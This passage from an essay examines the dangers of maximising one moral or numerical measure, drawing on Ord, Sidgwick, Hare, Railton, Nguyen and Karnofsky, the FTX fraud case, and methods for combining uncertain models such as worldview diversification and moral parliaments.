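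The harm done by deceit is hard to predict because it depends on who finds out and how they react. Estimates of a plan's value therefore tend to be noisier for deceitful plans than for honest ones. As with speculative charities, this noise means that choosing the option with the highest estimate selects deceitful plans too often.

People who act on one moral measure can also become less honest and loyal, because the measure doesn't count those qualities. A man who judges his days by how much he raises for bed nets will notice that an evening with a grieving friend raises nothing, and that telling a donor about a failed project may lose money. He can neglect friendship and honesty without believing they are worthless. A utilitarian would say that both matter, because people are happier when they can trust one another. But these benefits come slowly and are spread over many people, so an estimate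 of welfare can easily leave them out while counting an immediate donation.

The third mechanism, in which an agent leaves the conditions its model was built for, can turn a sensible rule of thumb into a bad one. Some donors think they should be risk-neutral and take any bet that raises the expected amount they can give. Suppose other people already give a cause $100 million, and the good it does grows with the square root of its total funding. A donor with $1 million can take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it. The bet slightly raises the expected good, because her money is too small a part of the total for diminishing returns to matter much. If she had more than about $8.7 million, the same bet would lower the expected good, and with $100 million it would do so by about 3%. The rule worked while she was a minor donor, but she could not have learned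 from her own experience when to stop using it.

### Ord's case against maximising

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a general argument against maximising in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagines someone who can save 1, 99 or 100 lives. Saving 100 is the only right choice under the usual account of utilitarianism. Ord prefers a version called scalar consequentialism, under which an action is better or worse in proportion to the good it does. Saving 99 lives is then nearly as good as saving 100, and the important thing is to avoid saving only one.

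In real choices, raising one measure from 99 to 100 may also affect other things. Ord imagines someone who takes up running. At first her times, health and mood all improve. If she comes to care only about her times, she may give up her career and relationships to cut the last few seconds. Ord explains this by imagining that she ranks her options by how much they help her main goal relative to what she must give up. The options at the bottom of the list help that goal only a little and may wreck everything else.

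In this invented example, a lawyer wants to donate as much as he can. Each dollar donated counts as a dollar of value, and the third column gives the value of everything he and other people lose at each step.

| Step | Extra donations per year | Cost to everything else | Net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels subscriptions he doesn't use | $2,000 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Moves to a cheaper flat | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
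| Takes a better-paid job | $20,000 | $5,000 | $22,000 |
| Works every weekend | $4,000 | $9,000 | $17,000 |
| Overcharges his clients | $3,000 | $60,000 | −$40,000 |

The first three steps give him 80% of the donations he could make. The other two turn this large gain into a larger loss. Ord recommends striving for excellence rather than perfection. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested that people should aim to "do most of the good" they can, and Ord liked the idea.

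The argument for easing off depends on people taking the harmless steps first. A lawyer who cared only about donations would have no reason to do that. If he started with the largest gains, he would overcharge his clients before he cancelled his subscriptions. Easing off protects people who leave the worst options until last because of ordinary scruples, but it does much less for someone who has begun to ignore those scruples.

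Ord's advice is also compatible with being very selective about charities. If the best charity does hundreds of times as much good as a typical one, donors who want to do most of the good they could do still have to find one near the top. Ord encourages people to look for ways to do ten times better than others have done. He objects to sacrificing everything else for the last few percentage points.

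A convinced utilitarian could reply that nothing else matters, so the last few percentage points are worth having. Ord answers that nobody should be certain of a single moral theory, so everyone should give some weight to other theories. He adds that even someone who is certain has to live and work with people who disagree, and can often do better by making deals with them.

He calls such deals moral trade. Suppose two friends are each about to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a political dispute. The donations would roughly cancel out. If they both give instead to a third charity that each considers worthwhile, each will think the world is better off. Each has to trust that the other wasn't going to support the third charity anyway, which is hard for strangers to verify. A maximiser who never compromises can't make these deals. The prospect of making them gives an agent a good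 reason to be open and cooperative, but less reason to avoid a breach of trust that it expects to keep secret.

### Theories that correct errors and cause them

Ord says that a theory which departs from current moral beliefs has more "reformative power", because it is less likely to share the prejudices of its time, so he doesn't conclude that people should stick to common sense. His main example is the early utilitarians, whose theory counted everyone's happiness equally and helped them notice victims whom respectable opinion ignored. Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century for legal protection for animals, better treatment of prisoners and the decriminalisation of homosexuality. John Stuart Mill argued for women's rights.

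The same independence can lead a theory to terrible conclusions. In a standard thought experiment, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. This is the better choice if only the number of lives saved counts, though utilitarians usually answer that the wider consequences would make it a bad idea.

Suppose common sense gives the right answer to 95 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, a theory gives the right answer to 90, and their errors are independent. Their answers will differ on about 14 questions. The theory will be right on 4 or 5 of these, so it can correct nearly all the mistakes of common sense. But common sense will be right on the other 9 or 10, so someone who always follows the theory will make twice as many mistakes as someone who always follows common sense. If the theory were right on 98 questions out of 100, it would be right in 72% of the cases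 where they differed.

Nobody knows these percentages for any real theory, so a disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong. Bentham and Mill argued for changes in the law, and reformers who do that have to persuade people who can point out their mistakes. A surgeon who acts alone and in secret has nobody to do this. Reformative power therefore seems safer in public argument than in private decisions to break a rule.

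### A standard need not be a method

Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter morally, have long replied to such problems by distinguishing a standard of rightness from a decision procedure. The standard determines which actions are right, and the procedure is how an agent chooses. Utilitarianism supplies the standard, but utilitarians can use whatever procedure produces the most welfare, which may mean keeping promises and telling the truth without calculating. Ord uses the term "naive utilitarianism" for the mistake of using the standard as the procedure.

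He illustrates this with the paradox of hedonism. Someone who asks every morning which cereal would make him happiest will probably be less happy than someone who just eats breakfast. Bias can also distort the calculation. A person who likes his friend's belongings may conclude that they would produce more happiness in his own house than in his friend's.

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that universal happiness can be the right standard without being the motive people should always act on. R. M. Hare developed this distinction into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). On the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned thoroughly, such as not lying. On the critical level, they work out which principles would have the best results if people generally accepted them, and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagines an all-knowing,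 unbiased archangel who would need only the critical level. People have limited knowledge, little time and a tendency to cheat, so they need both.

Peter Railton applied the idea to personal relationships in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In his example, Juan lives apart from his wife Linda and makes an extra trip to see her when she is unhappy. The fare might have done more good as a donation to Oxfam. If so, the trip may be wrong by the consequentialist standard. But Juan may still have the best character he could have, because a man who could coldly compare his wife with Oxfam might do less good over his life. Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan doesn't consult the standard when he books the ticket, but he would change his way of life if he came to think that way of life indefensible.

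Ord goes further and applies the standard to everything, including rules and character, a view he calls global consequentialism. He compares character to a multiplier on the rest of what a person does. Choosing a better cause might multiply someone's effect by a hundred, while character might multiply it by a number mostly between −1 and 1. This multiplier varies far less, but it can turn all the good into harm. These numbers are only illustrative. Many philosophers who put duty or virtue first reject this approach because they think lying, for example, is wrong for some reason other than its results.

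The reply works well for the charity director. She has good utilitarian reasons to adopt a rule against misleading appeals. It would keep her from acting on her own noisy estimates, and it would protect things like trust, whose benefits are rarely counted in the estimate for a single action.

### Who decides when to leave the rules?

Two-level views allow exceptions to moral rules because few people think keeping a promise matters more than saving a city. But the agent has to identify those exceptions using the same fallible judgement that made the rule necessary.

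Suppose breaking a promise does more good than keeping it on one occasion in a thousand, and an agent judges each occasion correctly 99% of the time. In 100,000 occasions, she recognises 99 of the 100 real exceptions, but she also mistakes 999 ordinary occasions for exceptions. So when she concludes that she should break a promise, she is right only about one time in eleven.

She may still be wise to act on that conclusion if missing an exception would be disastrous and a false alarm would only annoy somebody. But she also has to estimate the stakes, and she is most likely to see an exception where she has overestimated them.

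Hare advises doing most of the critical thinking in advance, when there is time and less temptation. Railton's Juan needs only to be generally willing to reconsider his life, without checking every decision as he goes. An agent can also leave the decision to other people, such as a board or a court. Each of these approaches leaves the agent fewer exceptions to decide on when tempted, but none can guarantee that justified exceptions will be made.

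Sidgwick saw that if a rule works because most people follow it, a well-informed utilitarian might do more good by breaking it in secret. He accepted that this could be right, and that utilitarians might have reason to keep the conclusion itself fairly quiet. Bernard Williams later mocked this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors who thought they knew better than the people they ruled. Someone who believes he belongs to the well-informed few can treat every public rule as advice for others, and that belief is unreliable because it is flattering.

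An agent can also follow a moral rule while defeating its purpose, as the Soviet factory did when it met its requirement with one gigantic nail. A salesman who never lies but otherwise says whatever sells the most cars will become very good at choosing true statements that mislead. As long as he treats honesty as a limit on his sales, he has a reason to go right up to it.

Hare argues that people should learn their principles deeply enough to feel guilty when they break them. A salesman who cares about not deceiving his customers won't look for loopholes, but he will also find it harder to deceive someone on the rare occasion when he should. Making a rule harder to abuse also makes justified exceptions harder, so a two-level theory has to accept some mistakes of both kinds.

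The reply also doesn't help if the standard itself is incomplete, because rules can correct a bad estimate of welfare but can't make up for what the standard leaves out. If fairness matters for its own sake and the standard counts only welfare, rules chosen by that standard will protect fairness only as far as fairness makes people happier.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) describes how he reportedly chose a career in finance over charity work so that he could earn more and give more. He did so on the advice of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at over $25 billion. In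 early 2022, 80,000 Hours described him as the largest single source of funding committed to the movement's projects.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in January 2022, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen then offered him a game, to be played repeatedly, with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried first said that a second Earth in the same universe might not double the value, and asked how anyone could know the odds. Cowen told him to set those doubts aside and warned that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

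The table shows what repeated play would do.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if something is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

The expected number of Earths keeps rising while the chance that any survive approaches zero. Some philosophers take results like this as a reason to reject risk neutrality, and others accept them. Real bets add another problem, because somebody has to estimate the odds. Suppose the true chances of winning the bets a trader considers average 48%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and his estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. If both follow bell curves, the bets he estimates at 51% really average 49.5%. If he keeps taking them, he will lose everything, and the bets won't even have raised his expected wealth.

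FTX collapsed in November 2022. The following year a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). In June 2026 the appeals court found that he had reassured customers about their money while spending it on property, political contributions and investments.

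Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge wrongly kept out evidence that FTX could have repaid everyone. The appeals court answered that the fraud was complete once the money had gone to Alameda, however sure he was that he could repay it. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reports that his petition of September 2026 repeats the argument and adds that customers have now got their money back with interest. Legally, a defendant can't excuse the taking by predicting that it will turn out well. Ord similarly thinks the conduct would have been morally wrong even if the trades had saved the company.

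The jury did not have to decide whether a moral theory had motivated Sam Bankman-Fried. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, came closer to the question at sentencing. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) relays a reporter's live account in which Kaplan called Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports that Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" that he would not be caught. Such a bet could equally come from maximising expected value with a poor estimate or from ordinary greed.

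Commentators disagree for the same reason. According to Carmichael, one of the main criticisms of effective altruism is that its narrow utilitarian basis encourages people to pursue good ends by harmful means. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that he had thought worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas were speculative and unlikely, and that he was "probably wrong". Before the trial, Ord said he suspected that Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian who had heard the warnings against calculating everything and taken them for good public relations. If so, that reading led him directly to Sidgwick's exception for acts done in secret.

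But Ord also told 80,000 Hours that this explanation might be too clever. Bankman-Fried had unusual moral beliefs and committed an unusually large fraud, but it doesn't follow that one caused the other. Pride, shame and stimulant use could explain much of it. Wiblin pointed out that similar scandals had happened at other financial firms where moral philosophy played no part. Both men thought the bets were bad even by utilitarian standards. The movement already had a lot of money, so gaining more would have done less good than a collapse would do harm.

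That last argument is weaker than it looks. A perfect utilitarian would have refused the gambles if they were bad for total welfare, but the worry is about people who try to maximise welfare and misjudge it, and they will often do things that are bad by their own standard. The other arguments are better. Many people with similar views have never stolen anything, and plenty of large thefts were committed by people who had never heard of utilitarianism. His public remarks fit both explanations. Maximising may have made the risks easier to justify, but the evidence doesn't establish that it caused the fraud.

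According to the Cowen interview, when Bankman-Fried first tried to stop eating meat, he would stand in the cafeteria considering the good vegetarian options for four minutes and then order a steak and cheese sandwich. After six months he adopted a flat rule against meat, and it worked immediately. He had discovered that a simple rule could serve his values better than deciding case by case. Alameda would have had to give up far more to follow a rule about customers' money than he gave up to follow this one.

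### When the measure replaces the value

An agent that has followed a bad proxy can normally regret it. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a case where this stops being possible. Someone with rich and subtle values, or values she is still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then takes over her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and after a while she pursues the step count for its own sake.

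A proxy can mislead someone without changing her values. If a doctor tells a woman who tracks her steps that all the walking is ruining her knees, she will see that she has made a mistake and cut down. But if the step count has captured her values, she may see the same news as an obstacle to raising it. Similarly, a professor who was misled by paper counts is dismayed to learn that research got worse as the count rose, whereas one whose values have been captured still judges good research by how many papers it produced.

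Value capture therefore removes the signal that would normally lead an agent to correct the proxy, because by her present values nothing has gone wrong. Mateusz's typology would leave this case out, since it includes a failure only if the agent would later see that she should have acted differently.

Coming to treat a measure as the definition of what is good also differs from responding to an incentive. Ord recalls that when FTX money was available, large prizes for blog posts meant he could probably have earned more as a blogger than as a philosopher. A philosopher who switched for the money would still know what good philosophy was and could return to it when the prizes stopped, but one who had come to think that the best philosophy was whatever won prizes would have no other standard to return to.

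Nguyen objects to where the new values come from, not to the change itself, since people's values change all the time and many are glad of it. Institutions design measures that are easy to collect and that let them compare thousands of people, so a value taken from such a measure is unlikely to fit any one person's life. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but thinks Nguyen hasn't shown exactly what. Every proxy leaves out part of what people value, but it may still be worth using when the full value is too complicated to measure, because people have to decide somehow. Neth's own test is whether maximising the proxy leads to worse outcomes, which only works if the true value stays fixed. If the agent's values are changing, somebody first has to decide whether to judge the outcome by the old values or the new ones.

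### In defence of simple measures

The alternative to a crude measure is often one person's unaided judgement, which can be worse. Suppose an official has 100 units of medicine for two villages that need it equally, and the good done in each village is the square root of the amount it gets. He unintentionally favours the village he comes from and gives it 80 units. A rule that counted only sick children, and not sick adults, would split the medicine 60 to 40. The official's judgement loses 5% of the attainable good, and the crude rule loses 0.5%. Bentham's insistence on counting everyone's happiness corrected bias in much the same way, because it gave no extra weight to respectable people.

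A simple measure also makes people accountable. If the official has to publish the number of sick children and the amount of medicine in each village, anyone can see that he gave his home village four times as much, whereas the other village would struggle to dispute a claim that he had weighed everything carefully. GiveWell could find the deworming errors only because somebody had written the estimate down in a spreadsheet.

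These are strong reasons to measure, but they support using the number to check judgement more than maximising the number. The official can publish the count of sick children and still send medicine to a sick adult, as long as he explains why. This works while the people reading the figures listen to his explanations, but if they promote him on the figures alone, he has a reason to stop treating adults. After enough years, he may no longer think of them as part of his job.

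## Weighing several models instead of maximising one

An official who uses published figures to check his own judgement needs a rule for when the two conflict. He could combine everything he knows into one calculation and follow the result, or he could draw a separate conclusion from each source and weigh those conclusions against each other. Holden Karnofsky compared these approaches in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

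In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a cost-effectiveness estimate, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weighs their conclusions. A very uncertain perspective gets little weight, however high the stakes it implies. For example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

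Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then discounts for uncertainty. In his example, the discounts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space estimate is still higher if it started out more than 2,000 times as high, and a guess about the number of future lives can easily make it that large. A cluster thinker has the same information but treats the space estimate as one weak point, to be weighed against several fairly solid points in favour of vaccines.

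### Why limit an uncertain model?

When an estimate depends on many guesses, one bad guess can make it far too high. Karnofsky's example is an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. It depends on ten conditions, each of which Hanson thinks is 50% to 80% likely. If each has a 65% chance, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of them really has a chance of one in 100,000, the overall chance falls to about one in five million. Leaving out an unlikely condition would also make the estimate far too high.

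Discounting for possible mistakes may not help, because the person who might be mistaken also has to choose the discount. A drunk man who has calculated that he should jump from a height can't trust his estimate of how drunk he is. A firm limit on how much any unusual argument can change what he does would protect him better.

Karnofsky also cites evidence from forecasting, quoting the statistician Nate Silver, who reports that group forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones. Silver also reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that good forecasters combine many kinds of information in their own heads. Karnofsky adds that if one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, it would probably contain a coding error.

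He still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which he considers better for finding new ideas and for showing others where an argument might be wrong. He recommends using it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

### Averaging predictions is not averaging decisions

The forecasting record supports combining predictions. It doesn't follow that an agent should combine the decisions that each prediction would lead to.

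Suppose option A is worth 10 under every model. Option B is worth 1,000 under one model, which the agent thinks has a 5% chance of being right, and −5 under all the others.

| Method | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value across models | 10 | 45.25 | B |
| Vote weighted by credence | 95% | 5% | A |
| Average value, with every model's figure capped at 20 | 10 | −3.75 | A |

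Averaging the models gives B a value of 45.25, which is a reason to choose it. If the credences are accurate and the agent faces 100 independent choices like this one, always choosing B brings 4,525 on average, while always choosing A brings 1,000. An agent who follows the vote chooses A every time, which is the better option in 95 cases out of 100 but loses more than three-quarters of the value that B would bring on average.

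Rob Wiblin made a similar objection in a comment on the GiveWell post. He suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but fails in the cases that matter most. In his example, a charity that promotes space colonisation gets the maximum score of 5 for its potential impact. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, and the score stays at 5.

Karnofsky denied that cluster thinking sacrifices average results. His best argument is that an agent can rarely trust its credence in an extreme claim. Option B beats A only if the model favouring B has more than about a 1.5% chance of being right, and few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% one. B may also have attracted attention because one model overrated it, as with the optimizer's curse. If a model given 5% credence is right only 1% of the time, B is worth about 5 on average and the vote for A is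 correct.

This justifies lowering the credence, but an agent that has already done so has no further reason to ignore the stakes. The vote and the cap make sense mainly as crude protection for agents that can't correct their credences. The cap must also be set at some value, and that choice can determine the result. In the example, A wins if the cap is below 295 and B wins if it is above.

### What the vote and the cap cost

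A majority vote among models can break several standard axioms of rational choice.

*Transitivity* requires that an agent prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose an agent gives three models equal credence. One ranks the options A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three models prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the agent follows the majority and pays a little for each apparent improvement, it can keep trading C for B, B for A, and A for C until it runs out of money.

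*Contraction consistency*, which is related to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the winning option to still win when a losing option drops out. Suppose models with 40% of the credence favour new clinics and models with 60% favour a new school. If the list contains two nearly identical school plans, they may get 30% each, and the clinics win. If one school plan then drops out, the other gets the full 60% and beats the clinics.

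Voting can also violate *dominance*, which forbids choosing an option that is worse than an alternative under every model. Suppose there are three equally credible models and three proposals. Each proposal is worth 1 under two models and −10 under the third, and the model that gives −10 is different for each proposal. All three proposals pass by two votes to one, but their total value is −8 under every model, so rejecting them all would have been better.

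The cap preserves transitivity, because every option still gets a single number. But an option worth 20 under every model now ties with one worth 1,000 under every model, which violates strict dominance. A limit that values approach without reaching avoids the tie, but the agent will still give up enormous gains to avoid small risks.

Averaging without a limit can let a tiny credence decide the choice. If B's best case were worth a million instead of 1,000, a credence of 0.0015% would be enough to choose B. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, cite a proof by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. Unlimited averaging is reckless in this sense, the cap is timid and the vote is intransitive, so an objection to one of them isn't enough to show that another is better.

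### Rival models and repeated measurements

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, offers a formula that takes account of both the size of an estimate and its reliability. If model *i* estimates the value of an action at *eᵢ*, and the uncertainty of that estimate has a standard deviation of *uᵢ*, then

combined estimate = Σ(*eᵢ*/*uᵢ*²) / Σ(1/*uᵢ*²)

This is shrinkage again, with each model treated as a noisy measurement of the same quantity. Suppose a rough model gives an action a value of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, and a more reliable one gives it −5 with a standard deviation of 10. The combined estimate is −4.9.

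In a comment on the blog post, Beckstead tested the formula on two confident models. One gives 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula combines them into an estimate of 1,089, which is almost impossible according to either model. He asked why Karnofsky didn't average the two estimates, weighting each by the probability that its model is right. With equal probabilities, that would give 5,500. Karnofsky defended 1,089 as reasonable because the lower estimate is more precise.

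Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, explained why the two methods differ. Multiplying by probabilities assumes that exactly one of the models is right, while Karnofsky's formula treats them all as independent evidence. Neither assumption is ever quite true. But when two models give such different answers, both with high confidence, the most likely explanation is that one of them contains a serious mistake, and Cotton-Barratt advised going back to look for it. If there is time, that seems better than using either average.

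### Splitting money between outlooks

A funder can divide its money among several models instead of choosing one. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and was known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, calls this worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

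In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky illustrates the problem by comparing bed nets with campaigns to persuade companies to stop caging hens. A charity that distributes bed nets could save a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns could spare over 200 hens per dollar, which he treats as one year of hen life for every cent. They therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't matter. A funder that maximised the average across these two views would back the campaigns even if it had only 1% credence that hens matter equally.

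One of Karnofsky's two main arguments for splitting the money relies on diminishing returns. Suppose ten times as much money does only twice as much good within any one worldview, and one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Giving that worldview all the money achieves 10 units of good, while an even split achieves 14. But once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, giving it all the money does more good, so this argument can't justify splitting money between nets and hens if the ratio is close to 10,000. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar value.

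The other argument treats worldviews as people with different values who don't yet know which of them will control the money. They might agree that whoever gets it should fund everyone's best opportunities. With the same diminishing returns, the person who gets the money gives up at most half of what they could have achieved by their own standard, and each of the others gains a great deal.

The funder still has to set the shares. A 2018 update by Open Philanthropy proposed dividing the money into buckets, each with its own standard for grants. The shares would depend on how plausible the organisation found each worldview, how good the giving opportunities were by that worldview's standard, and what deals people holding different worldviews might make with one another. Staff would enter their own figures and discuss the medians, and the funders would make the final decision. Open Philanthropy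 expected at least half the money to go to improving the long-term future and about a tenth to straightforward charity, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations.

The update also shows why worldviews are hard to compare on a common scale. Suppose a funder has 90% credence that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human, and 10% credence that a human matters as much as a billion chickens. If the funder measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.9% of a human on average, so a human is worth about 111 chickens. If it measures everything in chicken lives, a human is worth about 100 million chickens on average. The choice of unit therefore determines who gets the money, even though the credences are the same.

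Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and one that includes animals. The organisation divides its funding among them by how credible it finds each one overall, and admits that it has no precise formula. It accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) describes how giving each cause a fixed sum every year can do less good for every cause than shifting money between years. Suppose health and animals each get $50 million a year. A million dollars does 10 units of good for animals this year and 2 next year, while for health the figures are 2 and 10. Over two years each cause achieves 600 units. If animals got all the money this year and health got all of it next year, each would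 achieve 1,000. Health could also reach 1,000 on its own by saving this year's money, but animals would have to borrow against next year's.

Sempere accepts that trading between worldviews could probably fix this, but he regards such fixes as hacks and suspects a deeper problem with the approach. The deals in the 2018 proposal attempt this kind of trade, but worldviews can't negotiate, so the same staff have to guess which terms would suit each one. One reply comes from Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who says he trusts philosophy "a little bit less" than his critics do. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes this remark and then tries to derive the policy from a formal framework anyway.

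### A parliament of moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a moral parliament for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. He offered this as a metaphor and didn't think it was "literally and exactly correct".

Newberry and Ord add a voting rule in which the delegates believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a small party something to bargain with, because every vote changes the odds. But the agent actually chooses the option with the most votes, so it never ends up with one that almost nobody supported.

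Their example is Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least.

| Moral theory | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Kira eats the pork pie if she follows the theory she finds most credible, and the linguine if she picks the dinner most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. That seems doubtful, since three of the parties, with 90 delegates between them, could agree on linguine, and the remaining ten delegates have little to offer them in return for switching to curry.

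A minority in a moral parliament has more to trade when the parliament considers many decisions at once. Suppose 5 delegates favour option B from the earlier example and 95 favour option A. The two parties also disagree about 20 other matters, each worth 15 to either side. If the five give up their votes on all 20, the majority's chance of winning each rises from 95% to 100%, for a total expected gain of 15. By conceding the choice between A and B, the majority loses 95% of 15, or 14.25, so it should accept the trade. The small party then gets the option it values at 1,000, even though nobody has compared the two theories' units.

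The parliament can therefore take stakes into account without giving a theory more power just because it treats everything as enormously important. But if it handles decisions one at a time, it can't make these trades, and it has the voting problems described earlier. Newberry and Ord acknowledge both problems and say that a parliament covering all the decisions of a lifetime would avoid them but would be far too complicated to use. They also admit that their account is incomplete, and that specifying it fully might be as hard as finding the ideal form of government. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use the mathematics of bargaining to try to make the idea more exact.

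### When the models fail together

All these methods depend on the models making different mistakes. Karnofsky's formula assumes that their errors are uncorrelated, and he conceded to Cotton-Barratt that this assumption exaggerates how much each extra model adds. If all the models are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, an average of *n* models is as accurate as an average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) independent ones.

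| Correlation between errors | Independent models that ten are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Near-copies of a model also distort the average. If one model gives 100 and another gives 10, the average is 55. Adding a slight variation of the first model, which also gives about 100, raises the average to 70, although the agent has learned almost nothing. Colin Rust, a later commenter on the GiveWell post, gave a formula that corrects for this using the correlations between the models. It would put the estimate back at about 55, but it requires knowing the correlations, which the agent can rarely measure.

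Models often share data. The sources that agreed about deworming before GiveWell found the errors, for example, all relied on one spreadsheet.

The models may also all come from one person. One commenter on the blog post pointed out that a cluster thinker consults only her own beliefs about other perspectives. She also decides how much each one counts. Beckstead worried that this makes it easy to rationalise, because someone with ten arguments for her view can lose one and reply that she still has nine. The staff medians in Open Philanthropy's proposal reduce any one person's influence, but people who choose to work for the same funder may have similar blind spots.

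The most serious problem for an agent that optimises hard is something valuable that all its measures leave out. An average of three measures of clinics still leaves out schools, so a council that maximises it will spend nothing on schools. Sets of proxies in machine learning have the same limit.

Combining the models can help a great deal if they leave out different things. In the earlier example of 100 equally valued goods, an agent whose proxy covers half of them gets 71% of the attainable value. Ten models that all cover the same half do no better. If each model covers its own random half, an agent that maximises their average gets about 95%, because a good has only one chance in 1,024 of being left out of all ten.

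Agreement among models is also weak evidence when optimisation has moved beyond the conditions in which they were built. Ten analysts who fitted straight lines to the records in Garrabrant's example would all overrate the option with the highest score. A colleague who allowed for a curve would see how uncertain that option's value was, but the other ten would outvote her.

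## Ways of limiting optimisation, and their costs

If ten analysts out of eleven make the same mistake, averaging their forecasts won't protect an agent that relies on them. Optimising less hard might, because such mistakes usually do the most damage at the highest scores. There are several rules for doing this, but each requires the agent either to give up some real gains or to know something it may not know.

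### Stopping at good enough

*Satisficing* means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in 1955. The design blog UX Tigers describes a model he published the following year, in which an organism searches for food scattered across a landscape. It starts searching when its hunger reaches a certain level and eats the first food that passes a threshold. This is enough to keep it alive, although it never compares meals.

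An agent can set its threshold by what it needs, as the organism does. It can also learn from experience, raising the threshold when good options turn up quickly and lowering it when they don't. If it knows what searching costs, it can calculate the threshold. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each interview costs an employer as much as 2 points are worth. Once the employer has found an applicant who scores 80, the next applicant has a 20% chance of scoring higher, by 10 points on average. The expected gain from another interview is therefore 2 points, which equals its cost, so the employer should hire the first applicant who scores 80 or more.

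A threshold calculated this way is itself the result of maximising, and the other two methods rely heavily on judgement. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) notes that most theories of satisficing leave at least one basic question open, such as when an agent should satisfice at all.

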